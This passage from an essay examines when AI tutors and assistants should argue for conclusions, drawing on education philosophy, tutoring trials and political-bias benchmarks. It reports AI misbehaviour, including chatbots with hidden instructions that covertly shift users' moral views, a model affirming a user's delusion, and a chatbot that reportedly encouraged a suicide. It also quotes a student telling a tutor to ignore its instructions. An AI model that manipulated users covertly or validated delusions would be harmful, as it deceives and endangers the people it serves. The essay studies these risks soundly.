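The mass cancels out, so both stones speed up equally. The feather lags behind only because air slows it down. On the Moon, which has almost no air, an Apollo astronaut dropped a hammer and a feather together, and they landed at the same time.

A refutation text does the same thing in print. It states the misconception, says it is wrong, and explains the correct idea. An ordinary expository text gives only the correct idea, so a student can memorise the formula for the exam and still expect the heavier stone to land first. According to one theory that Schroeder and Kucera discuss, an old idea stays in long-term memory permanently and competes with the new one whenever the subject comes up. Stating the misconception next to its correction brings both to mind at once, which helps the student rely on the correct one.

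Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons from 33 studies, with 3,869 participants. People who read refutation texts scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on tests than people who learned in other ways, which means the average refutation-text reader would do better than about 66% of the comparison group. When the comparison was only with expository or scientific text, the advantage was 0.36. Extra length doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because it was 0.45 when the two texts differed in length by less than 10%. The advantage was also about as large on tests one to four weeks later as on the same day.

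The true effect may be smaller, since journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. When Schroeder and Kucera adjusted for this, their estimate fell to 0.28, and in the six comparisons from dissertations it was 0.11, which is not reliably different from zero. However, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered analysis of 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished, still found a consistent advantage for refutation.

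These studies probably underestimate how much a strict no-persuasion rule would hurt learning, because an expository text still gives students the right answer. Under a strict rule, a teacher could only report that physicists believe one thing and some other people believe another. On the other hand, some students may give the physicist's answer on a test without believing it.

### Which questions should a teacher leave open?

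Refuting the idea about falling stones is directive teaching, which aims to get students to accept a particular conclusion. In nondirective teaching, the teacher sets out the arguments and stays neutral. Hardly anyone wants all teaching to be one kind, so philosophers of education have looked for a rule for when to use each.

The best known is the epistemic criterion, which the philosopher Michael Hand defended in a 2008 article. Under it, teachers should leave a question open only when contrary views are all reasonable given the evidence and arguments. Otherwise they should teach the answer the evidence supports. A teacher who followed it would teach the physics of falling stones as settled, and would probably stay neutral on whether to lower the voting age.

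The behavioural criterion instead counts a question as open if enough people disagree about it. A poll could measure how many people disagree, but it isn't clear how many are enough. A few people deny that the Holocaust happened, but that doesn't mean history teachers should present it as an open question. A higher threshold would rule out the Holocaust, but evolution would still count as an open question because large numbers of people reject it.

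The philosopher Emily Robertson, as summarised by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, distinguishes disagreements among experts from disagreements between experts and much of the public. Evolution is an example of the second kind, where the two criteria lead to opposite conclusions. Hand's criterion is better here, because a student who hears only that people disagree about evolution doesn't learn that biologists have largely stopped arguing about whether it happened.

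A third rule, the political criterion, would let teachers steer students only towards conclusions that rest on values citizens of a democracy can be expected to share. Teachers could teach that racial discrimination is wrong, but would have to stay neutral on whether God exists, however good they thought the arguments were. The rule has some appeal, because the state makes children go to school and taxpayers of every religion pay for it. Under Hand's criterion, by contrast, a school that thought the evidence refuted a religion could say so to the children of believers.

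Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, responds to a current version of this view, which holds that schools may apply the epistemic criterion only within limits acceptable to politically reasonable citizens. He argues that the restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when its defenders try to avoid them. For example, a citizen may be reasonable about politics but reject evolution on religious grounds. If her objection counts, biology teachers can't teach evolution as true. If it doesn't count because the evidence is against her, the epistemic criterion still decides what schools teach.

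Hand's criterion has drawn objections too. Warnick and Smith think that its defenders overlook how many dimensions the problem has, and *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014), a reply to Hand in the *Journal of Beliefs and Values*, disputes that it should be the only test. For example, how a teacher should handle evolution in a class with many pupils from creationist families may depend on more than the strength of the evidence, since endorsing evolution outright on the first day could make half of them stop listening. But this seems to affect how and when the teacher should lead pupils to the conclusion more than whether the teacher should aim to do so.

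In *When to Teach for Belief*, Tillson (2017) defends the criterion only for "momentous propositions", which are roughly the claims that people have a serious interest in getting right. This restriction is sensible, since a school has no duty to convince anybody of a trivial truth. Tillson also rejects two of Hand's main arguments for the criterion. Hand still holds to it, and *Revisited* (2025) surveys the objections made in the intervening years.

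All of these rules still require judgement, because someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Teachers may decide that their own views are the reasonable ones, though school teachers at least answer to head teachers, inspectors and parents. It is unclear whether the same criterion would suit an assistant that talks to adults.

### Belief without reasons

A teacher can follow Hand's criterion and still teach badly, by drilling a true conclusion until nobody thinks to question it. In *Educating Reason* (1988), the philosopher Harvey Siegel describes indoctrination as producing beliefs, true or false, that people hold without regard to reasons. If a student would go on saying that all stones fall equally fast whatever evidence anyone showed her, her teacher has indoctrinated her, even though the physics is correct.

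By this standard, directive teaching is not indoctrination as long as students accept the conclusion because of the reasons for it and would reconsider if those reasons failed. Galileo's argument clearly meets the standard. A refutation text meets it slightly less clearly, because some readers may accept its conclusion just because it is in a textbook.

Young children are a problem for this account. A three-year-old learns that ovens burn, that hitting people is wrong, and that four comes after three, but she can't yet weigh the reasons for most of this. She also has to accept a lot before she can reason at all, because reasoning requires words, numbers and some trust in other people. So either all parents and nursery teachers indoctrinate, or teaching some beliefs without reasons isn't indoctrination.

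Siegel takes the second option. He thinks it is acceptable to teach a child something before she can assess it if this helps her become someone who asks for reasons and if she can later examine what she learned. This is plausible, but it means that whether her early teaching counts as indoctrination may depend on how her teachers treat her at twelve. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena instead emphasize whether the teaching leaves people closed-minded. Their approach handles a case that is awkward for Siegel's account, that of a person who can recite excellent reasons for a belief but would never seriously consider an objection. Arguably, a small child also does have a reason for her belief, because the adults who told her about the oven have usually been right, though trust is a poor reason if she never learns when to withdraw it.

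### Tutors that hold back the answer

With AI tutors, the opposite risk is that they give the answer before the student has thought about the question. The same 2024 announcement in which OpenAI told its assistant not to argue with a flat-earther includes an example where a developer has instructed a maths tutor to give a 14- or 15-year-old hints and never the full solution. The student presents a word problem about the dimensions of a rectangular garden and tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve it. In OpenAI's recommended reply, the model offers to work through the problem with the student, says they need to turn the description into an equation, and asks for ideas.

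OpenAI chose this example to show that a developer's instructions take precedence over a user's, but it also shows a model steering someone towards a fixed conclusion. If *w* is the width, then *w*(*w* + 3) = 40, so the garden is 5 metres by 8, and the tutor won't accept any other answer.

Developers have since turned the method into products. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude, OpenAI a study mode for ChatGPT, and Google a guided learning mode for Gemini. Each asks questions and gives hints before giving answers. Students can usually switch these modes off, and many have a reason to. According to FutureEd, Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use AI to get answers.

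It is also hard to build a tutor that holds back. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a tutor in which a component outside the model sets how much help to allow at every turn, and an automatic check enforces that limit. Instructions alone may not be enough. One professor who tried to set up a chatbot for class discussion changed its instructions several times and complained that "it kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

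### What the trials found

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on similar problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which had the solutions and a list of common mistakes from the teachers, and was instructed to give hints without the answer.

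| | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and then lowered exam scores by 17%. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests why. Students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" GPT Base got the practice problems right only about half the time, but its errors didn't seem to be the main cause of the harm. The researchers think that students used it as a "crutch" and so never learned the method. Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

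GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but its users learned no more than the students with textbooks. GPT Tutor had both the teachers' solutions and an instruction to withhold them, while GPT Base had neither, so the experiment can't show how much the withholding mattered.

A trial at Harvard had a much better result. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues gave 194 physics students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor, and reversed the order for half of them. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) gives preliminary figures, in which students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, with learning gains about twice as large. According to The Hechinger Report, the tutor did give answers, but it encouraged students to try a problem first. Students could also go at their own pace and get individual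 feedback, which a class of that size can't offer. The trial shows that a carefully designed tutor can teach well, but not which part of the design caused the gains.

The most direct test of questioning against explaining is recent. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 American adults who couldn't write an equation for a simple fencing problem. The participants practised on three harder ones. In the first, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, with a 10-foot gap for a gate, so the equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. After each attempt, a participant got one of four responses:

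- the correct equation
- the correct equation with a standard explanation
- the same explanation plus a few sentences from a language model about the participant's own mistake
- a conversation with a model that knew the equation but asked questions until the participant found it.

Participants corrected 64% of their errors through the questioning, and on test questions like the practice ones they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who had read explanations. They also found the session more interesting and less frustrating, though it took nearly twice as long. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the questioning would waste time. The personalised explanations were no better than the standard one, and neither reliably beat showing people the correct equation.

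This is good evidence that a tutor can do more by making people work towards an answer than by telling them why it is right. But the extra time may account for some of the gain, because no comparison group spent that time on additional problems. The participants were also paid to go through the questions. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial by Oreopoulos and Low of Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. When students made errors, they engaged with the tutor in only 17% of sessions, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the same as with Khan Academy's exercises without AI, and far less than the 0.32 found in studies of human tutoring.

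In the largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged lecturers to build whatever AI tools they thought would suit their courses, and randomly chose which classes would start first. The study covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, although the margin of error ran from 0.06 to 0.59. Nineteen classes had AI coaches that asked Socratic questions, usually alongside other tools such as simulations and practice exams. Li and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of different designs.

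Some of a tutor's benefit may have little to do with what it says. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools, in which every student had a chatbot that withheld answers. Students who also got practice problems in an order suited to their progress scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam.

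The trials therefore support holding back answers when teaching a skill, at least until the student has tried. They don't support holding back conclusions as a no-persuasion rule requires, because the tutors were there to get students to the right answer. They also don't show that questioning works better than refutation for correcting a misconception. People readily correct a slip like forgetting to subtract a gate, but the idea that heavy things fall faster is harder to give up because years of everyday experience seem to support it.

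### Is a leading question persuasion?

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy first doubles the sides, which gives four times the area, and then tries three feet, which gives nine square feet instead of eight. Socrates keeps asking questions until the boy agrees that the diagonal of the old square should be the side of the new one. Socrates claims to have taught him nothing, but many readers have noticed that Socrates suggests the diagonal himself.

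Socrates is still persuading the boy, and the tutor that questioned people about fences was persuading them too. Each knew the answer and chose questions to lead someone to it. A rule that forbade an AI to aim at a conclusion would forbid both this kind of questioning and refutation texts.

Asking questions can be an unusually good kind of rational persuasion, because a student who has to produce a reason herself has certainly had a chance to inspect it. Mitchell and Douglas's definition doesn't quite cover this case, since it requires the persuader to give the reasons, but that seems to be a fault in the definition. However, people can also accept an assumption in a question without noticing it. Asking "Why do the two stones land together?" presupposes that they do, which is what the student doubts.

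In mathematics, the student knows the tutor has an answer in mind, and she can check it by multiplying 5 by 8. But if she asks the same tutor whether 16-year-olds should vote, and it questions her only about the weak points of one side, she will probably end up on the other side and believe she got there by herself. This is worse than an open argument for the same conclusion, because she doesn't know there is anything to resist. It also fails Breakey's sunlight test, since she would trust the conclusion less if she knew how the tutor had picked its questions.

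A tutor can therefore fairly use Socratic questions to steer a student toward a conclusion if the student knows it is doing so and the evidence supports the conclusion. On questions that Hand's criterion leaves open, the tutor should challenge each side equally hard or say which side it is defending.

### What differs for children

Breakey accepts that the objection to paternalism is weaker for children, and the evidence on refutation texts gives no reason to treat them as an exception. In the two comparisons with primary school children, refutation texts had an advantage of 0.57 standard deviations, but these included only 179 children, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.10 to 1.03.

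The danger of indoctrination is greater. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a paper about primary mathematics, warns that uncritically accepting what a chatbot says is likely to be a worse problem for young children, who are still learning to monitor their own thinking. Children normally change teachers every year or so, and the new teacher, parents and classmates contradict the last one. If a child used the same AI tutor from age five to eighteen, the tutor's mistakes and habits of emphasis could go unchallenged for much longer.

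Siegel's condition suggests that such a tutor may tell a six-year-old that the Earth is round before she can follow the evidence. But it should answer when she asks how anyone knows, and return to the subject when she is old enough to understand evidence such as the Earth's shadow on the Moon. A chatbot has an advantage here because it can keep answering questions for longer than a tired parent can. It is unknown whether children taught this way would become more willing to question their tutor. The trials measured test performance, mostly among teenagers and adults.

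## On which questions should an AI argue for a conclusion?

Hand's criterion tells teachers to leave a question open when contrary answers are all reasonable. An assistant needs more guidance than that, because most of its users are adults, many of them haven't asked to learn anything, and a company with interests of its own runs it. Writers on persuasion have proposed several further conditions. Nobody seems to defend the whole set, but together they come to six:

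1. The evidence settles the question.
2. The user asked for the argument, or would welcome it.
3. The persuader could disclose the aim and the method without spoiling the effect.
4. The persuader has no stake in the answer.
5. A mistake would be costly and hard to reverse.
6. The user can contest the case and stop.

### What the conditions exclude

The first condition resembles a rule that Stephen John proposes for science communication, which McKenna calls "The Central Norm". Under this rule, communicators should make only those claims that the relevant discipline regards as well established. An AI that followed it would not argue for one side on abortion, for most forecasts, or for any cause of a fire that nobody has investigated yet. But the rule hardly restricts the methods of persuasion, and John tolerates less than full honesty, which conflicts with the third condition. In his example,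 a scientist gives a policymaker a spuriously precise estimate, which works only as long as the policymaker believes it is honest.

The second condition draws on Tsai's complaint about unrequested reasons and Breakey's appeal to what the listener agreed to. It rules out answering a request for a chicken recipe with the case for vegetarianism. It still allows much persuasion, since, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out, people willingly submit to persuasion when they sign up for coaching or a weight-loss programme. But it can conflict with the first condition. One user may ask for the best case for lower taxes, a question the evidence doesn't settle, while another may not want to hear that she is wrong about a vaccine. If Ahlstrom-Vij is right about overconfidence, the people who most need correcting are often the least likely to ask for it. The words "or would welcome it" cover such people,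 but a developer could use them to excuse almost anything, so it is safer for the chatbot to ask users whether they want the argument.

Breakey's sunlight test is a test of disclosure, and Anthropic's constitution contains a similar check. Such tests rule out methods of persuasion more than subjects. McKenna describes a philosopher who claims to present the facts without spin but gives a heavily slanted summary of the arguments for and against a favourite view. Chatbots are especially at risk of doing this because they write nearly everything in the style of a neutral summary.

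OpenAI's ban on agendas comes closest to the condition that the persuader has no stake in the answer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) warns of severe consequences if companies that can durably change people's beliefs put profit before users' wellbeing, and treats the arrival of advertising in chatbots as a warning sign. Read literally, the condition would stop a surgeon from recommending an operation. A narrower version would require only that the persuader doesn't gain more from one answer than from another. A general-purpose assistant would usually meet it on vaccines, but not on whether governments should regulate AI companies or whether the user should cancel her subscription to the assistant.

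Breakey and McKenna both treat high stakes as a possible excuse for methods that would otherwise be wrong. High stakes are a less obvious reason to argue in the first place, because they also make it worse to persuade someone of a mistake. Write *p* for the probability that the AI's conclusion is right, *B* for the good it does by persuading the user if it is right, and *C* for the harm it does if it is wrong. Persuading her does more good than harm on average if

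*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* and *C* are equal, the AI has to be more than 50% likely to be right, however high the stakes are. If a mistake would do four times as much harm as a success would do good, it has to be more than 80% likely to be right. If a success would do a hundred times as much good as a mistake would do harm, about 1% is enough. The ratio of harm to good therefore matters more than the size of the stakes. Tsai would also count pressing arguments on a person as a harm even when the conclusion is right, which the formula leaves out.

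The last condition is partly a matter of definition, since El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion as influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist. In practice, the condition excludes persuaders with power over the listener, such as Craig's doctor, and arguments too technical for the listener to answer. A chatbot seems to satisfy it easily, since anybody can close the window. But Tomaino found that people argue back less against an AI, which suggests that many users won't resist much even though they can.

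Disclosure, the absence of a stake and the freedom to stop depend mainly on the chatbot and the company behind it, so a developer can respect or violate them on any subject. The other three vary with the question:

| | Does the evidence settle it? | Has the user asked for a conclusion? | Which mistake is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A settled scientific question | Yes | Sometimes | Usually, leaving her in error |
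| Abortion | Only some factual parts of it | Sometimes | People disagree about this too |
| Moral advice | Sometimes | Yes | Depends on what she is considering |
| Leaving a job | No, much depends on what she values | Often | Usually, resigning too soon |
| A user in danger | Not how much danger she is in | Often not | Failing to urge help |

### A settled scientific question

The easiest case is a user who tells a chatbot that a vaccine causes a disease. Good studies answer the question, she raised it herself, and she can dispute the figures. The case is slightly harder if she mentions the belief while asking for something else, such as help with a letter to her child's school. A one-sentence correction and an offer to explain would then respect her request better than a lecture.

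However, the studies don't settle whether this child should have the vaccine. El-Sayed and colleagues note that rational persuasion can do harm when nobody in the conversation has all the facts. Their example is a person who follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Likewise, the vaccine may be wrong for a child who is allergic to something in it. The chatbot can argue straight away that the vaccine doesn't cause the disease, but before it argues that this child should have the injection, it needs to ask about the child or send the mother to someone who can.

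A user may also doubt the people who ran the studies. McKenna thinks distrust of scientific institutions is a bigger obstacle to accepting vaccines than clumsy communication is, and that the institutions have often earned this distrust through serious failings. An assistant that cites only official bodies to such a user is asking her to rely on institutions she doubts. It would do better to admit the real failings and, if the finding doesn't depend on trusting any one institution, explain why.

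A persuader could also try to get around the distrust by framing the issue differently. McKenna describes Dan Kahan's proposal to present climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for businesses to innovate. McKenna thinks someone persuaded in this way can be fully rational, because the framing removes a "block" that had kept them from recognising the scientific evidence. That seems right, provided the opportunity is real and the persuader doesn't hide the policies that a conservative would dislike. But an AI probably loses little by not using such framing, since neither moral appeals nor tailored arguments helped much in the British experiments.

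### Abortion

Whether abortion should be legal depends partly on what moral status a fetus has and what the state may require of a pregnant woman, and no study can settle either question. But people on both sides also make factual mistakes that evidence can correct. An opponent of abortion may believe that it causes breast cancer, though large studies have found no such link. A supporter of legal abortion may believe that a fetus doesn't move until the last third of pregnancy, but many women feel movement around the middle. An assistant can argue against both errors without taking a position on the law.

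Anthropic has at times trained its models to show more restraint than this. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that Anthropic has trained its models on since early 2024. In one, Claude says that it isn't its place to offer an opinion or try to influence people's views on subjects such as abortion rights. Another covers all "topics that might involve biases" and describes Claude's role as to inform, not to challenge existing beliefs. Taken literally, the second trait rules out persuasion, so Claude would leave the errors about breast cancer and fetal movement unchallenged along with the moral convictions. Anthropic describes the process as experimental and says it regularly revises the traits.

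Both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to measure how fairly their models handle such subjects. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, which run from an angry left-wing question to an angry right-wing one. GPT-5 Thinking scored the answers from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased, by looking for five faults:

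- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for one
- refusing to engage without a good reason.

OpenAI's older models had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on angry ones, and angry left-wing questions led to more bias than angry right-wing ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show any political bias, but most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics, so the estimate is weak evidence about how often its political answers are biased.

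Anthropic used pairs of prompts instead. One prompt might ask for help with the case for the Democrats' healthcare policies and the other for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The test had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
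| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Later Claude models have scored about the same. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports scores of 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. The comparison between companies is rough, because Anthropic ran its own models with their usual hidden instructions and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any.

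Although a Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, graded Claude's answers, the choice of grader mattered less than one might fear. GPT-5's verdicts on even-handedness matched Sonnet 4.5's 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt had asked, so a model can be rated even-handed by some graders for giving bland answers.

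A model can score highly and still persuade its users. If it wrote an equally powerful essay for whichever side each user favoured, it could score 100% and leave them all more convinced of what they already thought. The test may also reward false balance. Some of its prompts ask what research supports a political position, and if the research is much stronger on one side, an honest model will give the two users unequal evidence and risk losing marks. OpenAI's test partly avoids this because it penalises one-sided coverage only on questions with several legitimate views, but someone has to decide which questions those are. None of the five faults it penalises is factual error. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that OpenAI's paper reveals something different from the objectivity the company advertises, and several of the faults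 do concern how ChatGPT talks to people more than whether it is right.

Users may disagree with the graders. Harrison (2025) reports a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers on contentious topics. The researchers could prompt many of the models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to seem neutral, as well as a political one. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its even-handedness while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". A company in that position has a stake in the answers, because it could please its critics by softening true claims that they dislike.

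For abortion itself, the conditions mostly favor reticence. An assistant should give the strongest case on each side, correct factual errors whoever makes them, and write a one-sided essay for a user who asks for one. It shouldn't volunteer an opinion on what the law should be. People who regard abortion as killing, or a ban on it as a grave injustice, will find this reticence appalling, and may say that the fifth condition requires the AI to speak. But the two groups would assign opposite values to *B* and *C*, so the formula can't help until somebody settles their dispute.

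### Moral advice

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether she ought to report her manager for promoting a relative who performs badly. Tsai's objection to giving unrequested reasons doesn't apply, because she wants an opinion. The assistant can also help with facts, such as whether her employer has a rule against this and protects people who complain. The remaining question is whether she owes it to her colleagues to take the risk.

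Teng and colleagues used the same promotion as an example in their experiment. They asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, aged about 23 on average, to rate how immoral various events were on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the events with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change the rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Participants also discussed four other events with a second chatbot, which kept to non-moral subjects. Everyone rated the events again immediately afterwards, and 47 did so once more after 14 to 16 days.

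| Average rating of immorality | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control conversations, same people | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Control conversations, same people | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The table gives little support for Teng and colleagues' claim that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. If we subtract the change in the control ratings, the push for leniency moved people by about 0.47 points both straight after the conversation and two weeks later. The push for strictness had a slightly larger effect after two weeks, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is still notable that the effect lasted, because conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days in earlier work that the researchers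 cite.

The measured effect may overstate the chatbot's influence. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. Ratings of the control events already averaged near the middle, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. The conversations also had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, so some participants may have changed their ratings without changing what they would do. The claim that people didn't notice the influence rests on their finding the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, because people can notice that someone is arguing with them and still like that person.

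The experiment mainly shows the risk of breaking the third condition. The chatbot had a hidden aim, and it chose its side based on the participant's rating rather than on which side had the better case. A user who asks for advice and gets openly stated reasons is in a different position. But the results also fail a rough version of the symmetry test, since chatbots moved people towards both strictness and leniency. Finding an AI's moral argument convincing is therefore only weak evidence that the argument is right.

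### Should an AI argue for moral conclusions at all?

The main objection to an AI arguing for a moral conclusion is that nobody can check whether it made people's beliefs more accurate. If an AI argues against a false belief about a vaccine, researchers can compare what people believe afterwards with what the studies found, and calculate a Brier score. Most moral questions have no agreed answer to compare beliefs with. A developer would have to trust its own moral views, or those its model picked up in training, and could spread a mistake to millions of people that no experiment would reveal. Teng and colleagues fear that even small effects could accumulate as billions of people take advice from chatbots, and make moral views less diverse.

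Another argument comes from the philosopher Alison Hills, who wrote in a 2009 article that people should aim at moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong, and that taking someone's word for it doesn't provide this. If a user reports her manager because a chatbot told her to, she may have done the right thing without understanding why it was right. This is a strong objection to AI systems giving moral verdicts, but a much weaker one to their giving moral arguments, because an argument supplies the reasons she needs in order to understand.

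Some moral conclusions are as secure as most scientific ones. A user who suggests that slavery was acceptable because it benefited the enslaved is making a moral mistake as well as a historical one. An assistant that corrected only the history would imply that whether slavery was acceptable is a matter of taste. OpenAI's rules tell its models to say clearly that slavery is wrong, so OpenAI already accepts that an AI may state some moral conclusions. It is hard to see why the AI should not also give the reasons for them.

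Withholding a verdict may also have moral effects. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were less willing to apologise after a reply that endorsed their behaviour than after one that criticised it. The experiments didn't include a neutral reply, but a user who describes how she treated her sister and gets only a list of considerations might take the lack of criticism as approval.

An AI can also argue about morality without claiming to have the right moral theory. If a user says she hates favouritism but sees nothing wrong with getting her nephew an interview at her firm, the AI can point out the tension and ask what the difference is. She might answer that an interview is not a job. This kind of argument relies on her own commitments, and she is well placed to judge whether the AI has described them correctly.

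The objection that moral advice is hard to check seems decisive against an AI that campaigns for moral views nobody asked about. It is less convincing against one that answers a request for advice, because a friend's moral advice is just as hard to check and few people conclude that friends should never give any. An AI advises far more people than a friend does, but that is a better reason for it to give its reasons and the best objection to them than to say nothing. In the manager's case, the assistant could say that it leans towards reporting the promotion because her colleagues have lost a fair chance, and that the strongest reason against it is the risk to her own job, which the assistant is in no position to tell her to take.

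### Leaving a job

Claire's choice between law and philosophy showed why good arguments can be out of place in a decision about one's own life. But some people want to hear them. A user might write, "I always lose my nerve. Talk me into handing in my notice." Her request satisfies the second condition, but it also matters whether she has already decided. People who hire a fitness coach have usually chosen their goal and want help reaching it. If the user has thought about quitting for a year and only dreads the conversation with her boss, an AI that encourages her is doing the same job as the coach. If she is just reacting to a bad day at work, the AI would be making the decision for her.

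When a user asks whether to quit a job she dreads, evidence can settle parts of the question. If she has $15,000 in savings and spends $3,000 a month, she can go five months without pay. If people in her line of work usually take about six months to find a new job, she will probably run out of money before she finds one. An assistant can argue for that conclusion as firmly as for any other calculation, but it can't calculate how much the money should matter to her.

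The stakes are also unequal, because she can still resign next month if she waits but may not be able to withdraw a resignation. Suppose the AI thinks it 60% likely that she would be better off leaving. If a mistaken resignation would do twice as much harm as a correct one would do good, the formula gives a threshold of about 67%, so the AI shouldn't urge her to resign. It could still argue that she should start applying for jobs, which would take a few evenings and commit her to nothing. The values of *B* and *C* have to come from her, though, and the AI should ask for them even if she would rather leave the judgement to the AI, as some users did in the study by Sharma and colleagues.

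### A user in danger

Suppose someone tells an AI that her family would be better off without her. She hasn't asked for an argument, and the AI can't tell how much danger she is in, so two of the conditions are in doubt. Almost everyone still agrees that the AI should urge her to get help, and the fifth condition explains why. If only one such message in fifty comes from a person in serious danger, and urging help does a hundred times as much good for that person as it does harm to each of the others, then the chance of serious danger is 2%. That is about twice the threshold above which urging help does more good than harm on average.

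Urging a user to call for help can still do harm. Someone who was sad but safe may feel brushed off by a telephone number and stop confiding in anyone. A developer that fears lawsuits also has a self-interested reason to have its AI give out the number and end the conversation. The AI can reduce the harm by continuing to talk and listen while it makes the case for help. It can also say openly that it is trying to persuade the user to call someone tonight, and the user remains free to say no.

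Delusions are more difficult, because a delusion is, more or less by definition, a belief held firmly despite strong contrary evidence. The results with DebunkBot came from volunteers who believed conspiracy theories, and they don't show that the same method would help a man who is convinced that agents are following him. Arguing with him could make him angry, or persuade him that the chatbot is one of them. Agreeing with a delusion is worse, though Claude sometimes did so in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. The AI can say that it sees no evidence of the agents, and then argue for a practical step, such as talking to a doctor or a person he trusts before he confronts anybody.

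He might be more willing to see a doctor about his sleep than about the agents. If the AI recommends the visit only for his sleep and hides its other reason, it fails the sunlight test. Breakey allows exceptions in rare emergencies, and this could be one, but the AI can honestly tell him that lack of sleep makes fear worse and that a doctor can help with both.

According to *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025), a summary of a post by Anthropic, the company trains Claude to respond to talk of suicide and self-harm with compassion and to direct people towards professional help. Claude's system prompt also includes instructions about this. The summary lists reducing sycophancy as Anthropic's other priority for wellbeing, which matters for people with delusions because agreement does them the most harm.

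The results have not improved steadily. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had got worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It said changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with this and some problems with child safety. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well on mental health as Claude Opus 5.

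Such results are hard to rely on for two reasons. First, short test conversations could miss a danger that builds over weeks. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after talking for six weeks to a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. Second, changing claude.ai's system prompt does not by itself fix the companion or therapy apps that other companies build on the same model, and people in distress may be more likely to turn to those apps.

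## How can an AI system be built to argue fairly?

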